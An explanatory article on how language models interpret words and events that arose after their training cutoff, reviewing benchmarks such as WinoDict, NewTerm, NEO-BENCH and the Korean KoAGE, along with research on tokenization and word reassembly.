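# How language models interpret words and events coined after their training cutoff

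## What happens when a model meets a word newer than its training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing that ends at some date. People go on using the program for months or years after that, while they coin words, give old ones new meanings and talk about new events. They ask the model about these things, have it translate sentences that mention them, and use it to judge whether a post is abusive. These tasks require the model to interpret words whose new meanings are absent from its training text.

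### What a model learns, and when it stops

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers take a snapshot of text from the web, books and other sources, and have the model predict each next piece of it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly improve its predictions. Whatever the model can do with a word such as "umbrella" comes from the sentences in which the word occurred, since developers don't enter definitions.

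Post-training comes next and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Further training then shapes its manner and priorities.

A model's weights stay the same after release. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, says that a dated snapshot is identical on every platform and does not change. Developers can instead use a shorter name that switches to the newest snapshot soon after it comes out, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Developers could in principle keep training a model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that major updates are rare because continued training is often impractical for large models and can damage what the model learned before.

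New information can reach the model only through its context, which is all the text it is given when it answers: the user's message, the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents or search results that software has added. A user who explains a new word at the start of a conversation can use it freely from then on. The next conversation won't include that explanation unless the product saved a note of it and adds the note to the new context.

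A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed set that the developer chooses before pretraining. A common word usually has its own token, while a rarer string is split into several, sometimes in places that look odd to a human reader. For example, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that OLMo 2, a model with public training data, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". A word with a new spelling usually has no token of its own, so the model receives it as a sequence of existing tokens. An unknown word therefore doesn't cause an error, and the model can always produce an answer.

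### The stated cutoff and the effective one

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and warns that the model may not be aware of anything later. These dates are approximate, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing how well models predict the future, points out that developers do not publish them as guarantees. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and some developers, such as Mistral, state none. The release date is the safer limit, at least for knowledge stored in the model's weights.

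More often, a model's knowledge ends before its advertised cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model actually reflects a given source, such as Wikipedia, and they stress that one model can have several. In their example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff in 2023 for tax advice. If the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022, the advice is out of date, and the user can't tell from the advertised date.

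Anthropic has published two dates per model, largely because a model has read something, but not a great deal, about the last months before its cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it listed July 2025 as the training data cutoff, but January 2025, six months earlier, as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable".

Training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, mostly because people keep writing about a month long after it ends. An event in March gets its news reports in March, but the court rulings, anniversary pieces, encyclopedia edits and passing allusions come over the following years. The problem is worse for new words, which often start in one small community and reach newspapers and dictionaries late. Suppose people write a steady ten pages a month that use a certain word. A snapshot taken two months after the coinage holds twenty such pages,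 while one taken after five years holds six hundred. The word is equally popular at both times, but a model trained on the earlier snapshot has far less to learn from.

The way developers gather text makes this worse. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web at intervals, and even a new copy consists largely of old pages. Cheng and colleagues looked for Wikipedia text in the training data of RedPajama, an open model whose makers had included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023, which had come in through the web copies. Software that removes duplicates is meant to catch these older versions, but it misses many near-copies. Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, concludes that a model may treat some topics as current while relying on stale pages.

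A count of years supports this. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, which ends in 2023, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a later, smaller one. Synthetic text doesn't help much with new words either. Anthropic (2026) lists text generated by other models among its training material, but a model is unlikely to have written much using words coined after it was trained.

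A model's coverage of new words declines gradually as its training cutoff approaches, so it may have nearly as little information about a word from the year before the stated date as about one from the year after.

### What can be new

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) defines a neologism as a term that represents a new meaning or sense, so an existing word counts if it gains a new meaning.

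The obvious case is a new form. "Doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for too long, is a blend of two familiar words. A new phrase combines existing words, as in "long covid", which names a condition that neither word names alone. Other new forms are borrowed from another language, sometimes whole. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Chinese speakers adopting the Japanese word for a school's cultural festival. Others are translated. "Pig butchering" is an English rendering of a Mandarin expression for a fraud in which the swindler cultivates a victim for weeks before taking the money, which is hard to guess from the literal meaning of the English words.

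Semantic neologisms are existing words that have gained a new sense. "Gammon" means cured ham, but in the late 2010s it also became a British political insult for red-faced older men with loud conservative opinions. Zhao and colleagues also give a Chinese example, in which the expression for fish farming now also means keeping several romantic prospects going at once.

People, products and events are not neologisms in the strict sense, and collectors of new words usually filter out their names, but they pose much the same difficulty for a model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out in September 2026, so its release cannot appear in the training data of Claude Fable 5, which ends in January of that year. An event can also be new to a model without introducing a new name. Early on December 4, 2024, a gunman shot dead Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside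 a New York hotel. Every word in that sentence was already in use, but no text written before that day could have reported the shooting.

### Four routes to a meaning

In an invented example, renters start using the verb "lensfish" to mean advertising a flat with wide-angle photographs that make the rooms look bigger. The word is based on "catfish", which means to deceive someone online with a false identity. A user pastes the sentence "The agent lensfished us, so we pulled out before paying the deposit" into a chat and asks what it means.

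Recall is giving a word's meaning from training alone, with no context supplied. A word newer than the training data leaves nothing to recall, so the best answer a model can give this way is that the word is unfamiliar. It may instead make up a definition and state it as confidently as it would define a common word. If the word had appeared a few dozen times in the training text, the model might recall a partly correct meaning, such as the one a single forum used before everyone else settled on another.

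The word's parts are more useful, since "lens" and "fish" are both familiar and the ending marks a past-tense verb. But the closest familiar term is probably "fisheye lens", which suggests that the agent took a distorted photograph of the couple. A reader who thinks of "catfish" gets much closer to the meaning, but the spelling doesn't show which reading is right. Real phrases can mislead models in the same way. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one model explained "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, when it is actually a code that customers use to tell a bartender they are not safe.

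Contextual inference means working out a word's meaning from the text around it. The sentence mentions an agent, a deposit and a withdrawal, and the word "so" presents the lensfishing as the reason for the withdrawal. The agent evidently did something unwelcome, which is enough to follow the story, but "overcharged", "insulted" and "lied to" would all fit equally well, and a translator would need to know which was meant. Combining the context with the parts of the word works better than using either alone, since a lens plus a suspicious renter suggests photographs. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a set of tests on new Korean words, separates recall from contextual inference by asking for a definition twice, once from the bare word and once with a single sentence that uses it.

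With retrieval, software fetches outside text, usually by web search, and places it in the model's context. If a glossary of renters' slang defines "lensfish", the model can report that definition. But someone or something has to start the search, and a page about the word has to exist. Such a page is least likely to exist in the weeks when the word is newest. The search engine may treat the word as a misspelling and return reviews of fisheye lenses. The entry it finds may be a joke, or give a different meaning used by anglers with cameras. The model still has to infer the word's meaning from its context, and the added text usually helps but can occasionally mislead it.

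People distinguish these routes from the outside, but the model carries out one computation over everything in its context, and its answer does not show where the meaning came from. A correct definition of "lensfish" could be a sound inference or a lucky guess from the spelling. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to control what information the model receives.

### When nothing looks new

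A new word such as "lensfished" produces an unusual run of tokens, which could prompt a model to be cautious or run a search, though models do not always use this cue. A new sense of an existing word gives no such cue. In "three gammons at the bar were shouting about the referendum", the grammar and the shouting rule out the old meaning, ham. In "the pub was full of gammon", the old meaning fits and the training text heavily supports it, so a model that answers with a remark about the menu has no obvious reason to look anything up.

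New senses of existing words are also hard for researchers to track. Kim and colleagues left them out of their Korean collection because a researcher can observe when a new form first appears, but it is hard to date reliably when a new sense becomes established. A program that scans for unfamiliar strings would have missed the new sense of "gammon" in 2018 because the word was spelled the same way in 1990.

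A new event can change the correct answer to a question without changing the meaning of any word in it. If someone asks a model whose training data ends in November 2024 who runs UnitedHealthcare, the training text provides a clear and well-supported answer, Brian Thompson. That answer was correct when the text was written, but Thompson was shot and killed in December 2024, and nothing in the question indicates that the answer has changed.

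A question can also depend on recent events without mentioning them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's knowledge seems to end. The model applied older, laxer American standards without expressing any doubt. Access to a search engine might not have helped, because a question about blood lead does not appear to require recent news.

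## How well do models understand new words?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built four benchmarks that test how well models understand new English words. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on whether the model sees the word alone, in a sentence, or with a definition. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, but comparisons within each benchmark still help show what makes new words difficult for models.

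### English benchmarks, 2022 to 2024

It is hard to be sure that a model has never seen a real word, so *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) used invented words and supplied their definitions. The researchers started from sentences in which a single word determines who a pronoun refers to. In one, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", so "they" are the councillors. If the verb were "advocated", "they" would be the demonstrators. The researchers replaced "feared" with "plested", added a definition (to be scared of something), and checked which reading the model rated as more probable. Guessing would be right half the time.

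On the easier of two sets of sentences, PaLM, a large Google model of the time, got 95.6 per cent right with the original words and 78.6 per cent right with invented ones, even though its input included the definition. Ten volunteers got 91.7 per cent right with the invented words. When the researchers attached the new definitions to existing English words instead, PaLM's score fell slightly further, to 75.6 per cent, and on the harder set it fell from 68.5 to 60.4 per cent, apparently because the familiar meanings interfered.

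In *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) used real slang and gave the model a usage example instead of a definition. They started with 7,220 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define a slang term. All were added after January 2022, which was later than GPT-4's training cutoff. They removed unpopular and offensive entries, and a few that might not have been new to the models, which left 408. GPT-4 gave an acceptable answer for 47.2 per cent of the phrases when asked directly for the meaning, and for 79.3 per cent when told to reason step by step first. A program judged whether each answer was acceptable by its similarity to the reference definition, which is probably a looser standard than a careful reader would apply.

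They made a second version of the test, keeping each phrase but giving it a different meaning and a new example to match. GPT-4's direct answers were right only 21.0 per cent of the time on this version. If the model had relied on the example alone, the switch should have made little difference, provided the new examples were as informative as the old ones. Much of its earlier success therefore probably came from the phrase, either because the wording hinted at the meaning or because the model had seen it before. Accuracy on the second version rose to 84.9 per cent with a longer procedure that includes hiding the phrase and asking the model what would fit in the gap.

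In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model loses by not knowing a word, which neither of the previous tests shows. They asked every question twice, with and without the word's definition. For each of 2022 and 2023, they chose 300 terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries had added that year, favouring terms whose meaning a model could not guess from the spelling. GPT-4 then wrote multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about them, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. On average, 15 models answered 57.7 per cent of the questions about the 2022 terms correctly without the definition and 87.1 per cent with it. For the 2023 terms, the figures were 66.2 and 88.0 per cent. Larger models scored higher overall, but their scores dropped about as much as smaller models' did without the definition.

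One question included the term "tall relative", which means an influential patron. ChatGPT interpreted it as a relative who is tall. In other cases it answered from the rest of the sentence as though the new term weren't there, or filled a blank with a familiar word that didn't fit when the new term was correct.

The strongest models rarely made mistakes when given the definition. Three versions of GPT-4 scored above 96 per cent, although GPT-4 had also written and filtered the questions. Llama 3 70B, which had no part in that, scored about 96 per cent. It seems that by 2024 the best models could use a definition well, which PaLM could not, and struggled mainly when they lacked one. But the size of the gap between scores with and without a definition is specific to these terms, which the researchers had picked for their difficulty. Many English speakers would also fail on some of them, such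 as "Ziziphian", which refers to an inability to see the goodness in others.

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, NEO-BENCH, from 2,505 English neologisms that emerged around 2020 to 2023. They gathered most of them from Reddit and news headlines, and used Google search trends to pick out words that had caught on. For one experiment, they collected 100 sentences containing a new word and made a second version of each by replacing that word with an ordinary one that also fitted. Translation systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translated both versions into Chinese, and people graded the results. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the commercial translators got 34 to 47 per cent of the sentences with new words right, compared with 67 to 73 per cent of the versions with ordinary words. Across all the systems, a single new word lowered translation quality by 43 per cent on average.

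The new word must account for the drop, since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, but misunderstanding the word is only part of the reason. GPT-4 handled 64 of the 100 words correctly in every other test, yet it translated only 53 per cent of the sentences containing them well. For the 13 words that it got wrong in more than one test, the figure was 31 per cent. A translator often has to paraphrase a new word because the other language has no settled equivalent, and that is difficult even for someone who knows what the word means.

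### Finding and dating Korean words

None of these researchers compared a model's results on words from before its cutoff with its results on later words. Kim and colleagues did so for Korean in October 2026 with KoAGE. The comparison required a date for every word and models with a wide range of cutoffs.

Their software searched 12.8 million documents, including newspaper articles, video comments, chat messages and transcribed conversations, as well as about 207,000 snippets from web searches. It looked for strings that dictionaries didn't list, words built on currently popular patterns, and expressions that writers introduced with a phrase such as "the neologism X". This produced 3.9 million candidates, many of them names and typos. A ranking program compared each with neologisms that lexicographers had already catalogued, and the researchers kept only the top 2,000.

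A language model then used dated examples of each remaining candidate and its frequency in each year to judge whether the expression had been new in Korean when it first appeared. A model from another company rechecked the doubtful judgements and a sample of the confident ones. A Korean-language expert reviewed 200 words that had passed and accepted 95.5 per cent of them. Most of the final list, however, comes from books by Korean scholars who track new vocabulary, which supplied 2,954 of its 4,271 words.

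KoAGE dates each word to the year of the earliest use in the right sense that the researchers could find in books, their own documents or the top 200 results of Korean news and blog searches. Someone may have used the word earlier, so this is the latest year in which it could have first appeared. For 90 per cent of the words that lexicographers had dated independently, the two dates were within a year of each other.

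Kim and colleagues used 2,504 words that first appeared in 2020 or later in their tests. For each of 21 models, they sorted the words by whether they appeared before or after the model's training cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a cutoff in September 2021, so 931 words fell before it and 1,474 after. For GPT-5.6 sol, with a cutoff in February 2026, the numbers were 2,422 and 82. They left out words from a model's cutoff year if they couldn't tell which month the word first appeared. Where a developer publishes no cutoff, they used the month of release as a safer limit.

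The definition test gave the model only the word in the first round and a sentence using it in the second. In both rounds, the model had to define the word in one sentence or reply that it didn't know. The second round covered only the 1,819 words that had a suitable real sentence. Another model compared each answer with a reference definition and graded it as exact, partial or wrong. The scores below count only exact answers and treat "don't know" as wrong, so they don't show how often a model made up a definition.

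The multiple-choice test used 1,230 real sentences, each with a new word removed. The model had to pick the missing word from four options. The three wrong options were a neologism formed in the same way, an expression that the collection process had rejected, and a near-synonym that did not fit the sentence.

### What the models could define

Thirteen of the models were proprietary, meaning they are available only through the developer's service. The other eight were open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. Each cell in this table gives the percentage correct for words from before the model's cutoff, then for words from after it.

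| Model | Cutoff | Defining the bare word | Defining it with one sentence | Choosing the word that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sept 2021 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 71.1 / 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 | 90.5 / 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | 51.2 / 21.2 | 70.9 / 49.4 | 97.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
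| GPT-5.6 sol | Feb 2026 | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (open-weight) | Feb 2026 (release) | 6.7 / 0.0 | 31.7 / 9.4 | 81.5 / 81.8 |
| Mean of 13 proprietary models | | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |
| Mean of 8 open-weight models | | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 59.8 |

Given only the word, the proprietary models defined 34.7 per cent of the older words and 11.1 per cent of the newer ones. One sentence of context raised these figures to 51.7 and 31.2 per cent. The models therefore did almost as well on words from after their cutoff with a sentence as on older words without one, but they still failed to define about two-thirds of the new words exactly. Kim and colleagues found that web search helped further but did not close the gap.

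The open-weight models did much worse, and could define almost none of the new words without seeing them in a sentence. These models were all fairly small, at 7 to 33 billion weights, so their size may explain the difference more than their being open-weight does.

Comparisons between individual models are less reliable, because each model's cutoff determines which words count as old or new. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 sol on bare words even though its cutoff is 13 months earlier, but its old words were also older on average. Few of the words were coined after the newest models' cutoffs, and GPT-5.6 sol's perfect score on choosing new words comes from only 22 sentences.

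The researchers ran the reasoning models on their lowest settings, which may understate what they can do with a sentence, since step-by-step reasoning had made a large difference to GPT-4 in the earlier test on English slang. The answers are also partly random. When the researchers reran part of the definition test on four models with randomness turned down, overall accuracy moved by at most 3.6 points, but between 12 and 21 per cent of the individual grades changed. The averages are therefore much more reliable than any single result on whether a particular model can define a particular word.

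### Recall declines before the cutoff

A model's recall of new words declines gradually in the years before its cutoff. If it learned words evenly up to that date, its recall would stay level and then drop sharply. GPT-5 has a cutoff in September 2024. Among the words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web, it defined 65 per cent of those from 2020, 46 per cent of those from 2022 and 28 per cent of those from 2024. It defined 23 per cent of the words from 2025 and 24 per cent of those from 2026, which it could not have seen if the dates are right. Most of the decline therefore came before the cutoff. Recall of the words from the scholars' books also declines through 2024.

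The researchers drew this curve for five models and found that each could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from its own cutoff year. They describe this as a regularity that holds whatever the model's overall ability. Their results for all 12 models with a published cutoff suggest a slightly weaker pattern, in which no model defined more than about 30 per cent but weak models could do far worse. The figure ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A user who knows only that a word appeared in a model's cutoff year should expect the model to be unable to define it.

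The likely cause is that training data contains little text from the months just before the cutoff. But older words have usually been mentioned more often too, so either age or number of mentions could be responsible. In the KoAGE documents, words at most a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old.

To separate age from mentions, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model with both as predictors to the results of five recent systems. Among words with equally many mentions, each extra year of age went with 3.5 more points of accuracy in defining them. Among words of the same age, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each unit of mentions on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 mentions to 50 counts for as much as going from 50 to 500.

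It isn't clear why age should matter once mentions are accounted for. One possibility is that the 12.8 million documents only roughly represent the models' training data, so age reflects mentions that the researchers couldn't count. Another is that later texts, such as encyclopedia articles, more often explain a word's meaning, which probably helps a model more than a passing use in a chat.

Models can fail to recall a word because it is rare, even if it appeared well before their cutoff. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean neologisms that appeared in newspapers between 2020 and 2024. Most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, after many of the words had appeared, yet average scores on most of the tasks were around 30 to 50 out of 100. Lee and colleagues conclude that the cutoff cannot be the only reason for the low scores, and suggest that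 neologisms are also hard because they are infrequent.

Chance may also affect whether a model learns a rare word. Deng and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the GPT, Claude and Llama models to see which dictionary terms the newer ones had learned. By their rough measure, the newer GPT model had learned 67 of the 2022 terms and 44 of the 2023 terms, and the newer Claude and Llama models had learned fewer. The three families had mostly learned different terms, partly because their cutoffs differed by some months. Each developer also gathers its own collection of text, so a word that occurs in a few hundred pages may be well represented in one collection and nearly absent from another.

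### Choosing a word and defining it

The scores for choosing the right word are much higher than the others, but they may overstate how well models understand new words in context. The proprietary models chose correctly 85.9 per cent of the time even for words they had failed to define on their own. They may have worked out the meaning from the sentence, or they may have eliminated the other options.

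The Korean word "hokangseu" means a holiday spent at a hotel close to home. It blends "hotel" and "vacance", the French word for a holiday. Suppose a test uses the sentence "We were too worn out to fly anywhere, so we booked a hokangseu for the long weekend." A reader can tell from this that a hokangseu is restful, that people book it and that it involves no flight. But a cabin in the woods, a day at a spa or a stay with a local host would also fit the sentence.

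Suppose the sentence has a blank in place of the word, and the options are "hokangseu", "danmato", "overseas holiday" and a garbled expression. "Danmato" is another Korean blend, meaning a sweet tomato, so it doesn't fit a sentence about booking something for the weekend. An overseas holiday would require a flight. A model can therefore choose "hokangseu" by elimination, without knowing that the word has anything to do with hotels. If asked for a definition, it might write "a short, relaxing break", which is true but would also describe the cabin. A grader would probably mark that as partially correct.

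Partial answers of this kind account for much of the difference between the tests. Kim and colleagues compared results on 1,225 words that appeared in both the multiple-choice test and the definition test with a sentence, nearly always with the same sentence. The proprietary models chose the right word 90.4 per cent of the time, while they gave an exact definition for 50.3 per cent of the words and at least a partial one for 80.6 per cent. So when a model chose correctly but did not define the word exactly, its definition was usually partly right.

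The options also affect the score. When the proprietary models chose wrongly, they picked the near-synonym 48 per cent of the time, the similarly formed neologism 43 per cent of the time and the rejected expression only 9 per cent of the time, so the test was often closer to a choice among three options.

In their English version of this test, Zheng and colleagues included an ordinary word that fitted the blank reasonably well. The models picked it 28 per cent of the time on average, although the writer had used the new word. A model may therefore fail to choose a new word because it tends to pick common ones, even if it would have understood the new word in someone else's sentence. Results differed most between tasks for semantic neologisms. Models often chose them correctly, but defined and translated them correctly less often than any other type, usually because they used the word's common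 meaning instead.

How much of this matters depends on the model's task. For a summary of the traveller's message, "a short, relaxing break" is good enough. But a travel agent's chatbot that answers "I'd like a hokangseu" by offering cabins has misunderstood the customer.

### Why recall after the cutoff is not zero

When given no context, the proprietary models correctly defined 11.1 per cent of the words from after their cutoff, although they should not have seen these words in training. If the split between older and newer words is unreliable, the models recalled some of these definitions from training, and the true effect of the cutoff is larger than the results suggest.

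A word can wrongly appear to postdate a model's cutoff if KoAGE dates the word too late or the stated cutoff is too early. In an initial check of 100 words, a human reviewer found earlier uses of 16, so Kim and colleagues searched more deeply. Either error should matter most for words that appeared close to the cutoff, so the researchers looked only at words that first appeared at least a year after it, for models old enough to have any. The proprietary models still defined 10.1 per cent of these words, so words near the cutoff cannot be the main explanation.

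A better explanation is that models work out the meaning from the word's parts. One Korean coinage from 2024 translates as "highball tribe", and even someone who has never seen it can guess that it refers to people who like highballs. "Mayongseonggil", from 2026, is harder to guess because it joins one syllable from each of four Seoul place names, Mapo, Yongsan, Seongdong and Gireum. The researchers rated words for transparency, meaning how easily they can be understood from their parts. Among words from after the cutoff, the proprietary models defined 19.5 per cent of the most transparent, 4.8 per cent of those in the middle and 1.9 per cent of the least transparent.

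The 1.9 per cent figure for opaque words also helps to limit how much the other explanations can account for. Late dates and misstated cutoffs should affect opaque words roughly as much as transparent ones, so if these errors had let many familiar words into the later group, the models would have defined more of the opaque ones. True recall of words from after the cutoff therefore seems to be close to zero, as expected, and most of the 11.1 per cent is inference from spelling.

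### Grading by another model

Grading tens of thousands of definitions by hand would take a long time, so Kim and colleagues used language models as graders. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers from all models outside the Claude family, and an OpenAI model graded the Claude models' answers, which avoids having a model grade others from the same company. Using a language model as the grader adds a source of error, because it has to judge whether two differently worded definitions mean the same thing and may have little information about the word beyond the reference definition.

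On a sample of 150 answers, the judge gave the same grade as a human expert 81.3 per cent of the time. They agreed 89.3 per cent of the time on whether an answer was exact, which is the judgement that determines the published scores. A second Korean speaker graded the same answers and matched the expert on 84.0 per cent, so the judge agreed with the expert almost as often as another person did. Much of the remaining uncertainty arises because there is no sharp line between a vague definition and a wrong one.

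The judge and the expert gave the same grade to 91 per cent of the definitions that models wrote from the word alone, but to only 72 per cent of those written with the help of a sentence. This may be because context tends to produce answers like "a short, relaxing break", which are hard to grade. The low scores for recall are therefore fairly reliable, but the exact benefit of a usage sentence is less certain and could shift by several points with a stricter or more lenient grader.

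### Beyond Korean

Korean speakers often form new words by keeping one syllable from each word in a phrase, which removes most of the clues to the meaning. Models also have less text to learn from in Korean than in English. For both reasons, recall for new English words may be higher than 11.1 per cent. But KoAGE leaves out semantic neologisms, whose definitions gave models the most trouble in English, and including them could lower the scores.

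The results for Chinese are broadly similar, but Zhao and colleagues did not separate words by each model's cutoff. The best of their 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7 per cent of the Chinese neologisms. Most of the models defined less than 40 per cent, and all of them scored higher on a second set of tasks that was mainly multiple choice. GPT-5.1 defined 50.9 per cent, less than any of the leading Chinese models. Korean developers had no similar home advantage in KoAGE. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, defined 30.0 per cent of the words from before its cutoff and 1.2 per cent of those from after it, well below Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 sol. A model's score in one language is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another.

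The general pattern is more likely to carry over. In English, Chinese and Korean, models are better at choosing a new word than at defining it, and in English and Korean they also do worse on more recent words. Kim and colleagues ran their collection software on English text from Reddit and news sites, where it accepted 370 neologisms, but they did not test the models on these words.

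## How do tokens and word formation affect the meaning a model assigns?

When a model can't recall a word and has little context, it has to infer the meaning from the word's form. A program called a tokenizer first splits the word into tokens, based on how often strings of letters occur and without regard to meaning. A new word can therefore be hard to interpret because the tokenizer splits it in an unhelpful place, or because its parts give few clues to its meaning.

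### How a tokenizer splits a new word

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds a vocabulary. BPE starts with single characters and counts every pair of neighbours in a large collection of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, adds that piece to the vocabulary, and repeats the count and merge until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Vocabularies ranged from about 32,000 to 262,000 entries in the ten models tested in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

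The tokenizer keeps its list of merge rules and applies them to any new text, with earlier rules taking priority, until none fits. The table below shows how an invented tokenizer with only eleven rules processes two words. "Deepfake" means a convincing fake recording or image made with AI. "Smishing", a blend of "SMS" and "phishing", means fraud by text message. An empty cell means the rule doesn't apply to that word.

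| Merge rule, in order | deepfake | smishing |
|---|---|---|
| (single letters) | d e e p f a k e | s m i s h i n g |
| i + n | | s m i s h in g |
| in + g | | s m i s h ing |
| s + h | | s m i sh ing |
| e + e | d ee p f a k e | |
| i + sh | | s m ish ing |
| k + e | d ee p f a ke | |
| a + ke | d ee p f ake | |
| ee + p | d eep f ake | |
| s + m | | sm ish ing |
| d + eep | deep f ake | |
| f + ake | deep fake | |

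Tokenization splits "deepfake" into its two meaningful parts, "deep" and "fake". *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) uses the word as an example of a compound whose gist people easily grasped when it was new. But the token "deep" alone doesn't reveal that it comes from "deep learning", the technique behind such fakes.

A tokenizer splits "smishing" into "sm", "ish" and "ing". None of these tokens means "text message" or "fraud", and "ish" also occurs in "fish" and "reddish". A better split would help only a little, because the word blends "SMS" and "phishing" but drops the end of the first and the start of the second.

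Real tokenizers also split ordinary words in this way. A person would divide "unhappiness" into "un", "happy" and "ness", but *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives examples in which a tokenizer divides "Ostriches" into "O", "str", "ich" and "es", and "bury" into "b" and "ury". This probably does little harm to words that are common in the training text, because the model can learn what the pieces mean together from repeated examples, which it doesn't have for a new word.

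### How a model puts the pieces back together

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the list at each position separately. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early sign that this process reassembles words. Researchers found units in a model that responded to "Libertarian", although the tokenizer had split the word into "Libert" and "arian".

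Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located where a model rebuilds a word that has been split into pieces. They took 8,933 English words that each have their own token in Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, and ran each word through the model once intact and once artificially split. They compared the model's internal lists of numbers for the two versions near its last layer, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. "Poor" split as "po" and "or" scored 0.91, so the model had largely rebuilt the word, but "error" split as "err" and "or" scored only 0.48.

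To find the responsible step, Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one. When they copied the attention output of an early layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's later representation moved towards "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, this change closed 53 per cent of the gap between the failed and successful runs. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the MLP output closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention seems to bring in information about the earlier piece, which the MLP then seems to combine with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in the early part of the network in all twelve models they tested.

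Failures at this stage affect the model's next predictions. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

The experiment needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so it covered only words that the model already knew as single tokens. A new word has no such version, and the model has no stored meaning for it. The model may still be able to work out part of the meaning from the word's pieces. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of words step by step before they assemble the whole, which suggests that they also represent units smaller than a word. If so, a model could combine "doom" and "scroll" without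 having seen "doomscrolling".

A model can recognise the parts of a new word but combine them incorrectly. In one sentence that Zheng and colleagues collected, someone was "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization", and a translation system produced Chinese that means roughly "the doom rolling in the decline of civilisation". The system translated both "doom" and "scrolling" but got the relation between them wrong.

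### The effect of the split itself

Models tend to do worse on text that contains words the tokenizer has split. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* reports this for a variety of tasks, but the comparison can't show that splitting causes the problem. Tokenizers split rare words more often, and models learn less about rare words however they are split.

In a collection of English neologisms studied by Zheng and colleagues, however, how finely a tokenizer split a type of word was a poor guide to how well models understood it. The tokenizer of LLaMA, an early Meta model, split words and phrases for new concepts, such as "long covid", into the shortest pieces. These averaged 2.36 characters, compared with 2.98 for blends and other derived forms and 3.24 for existing words with new senses. Yet models defined and translated the terms for new concepts best. Popularity may explain this, since most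 of the words with too little search traffic to chart were derived forms.

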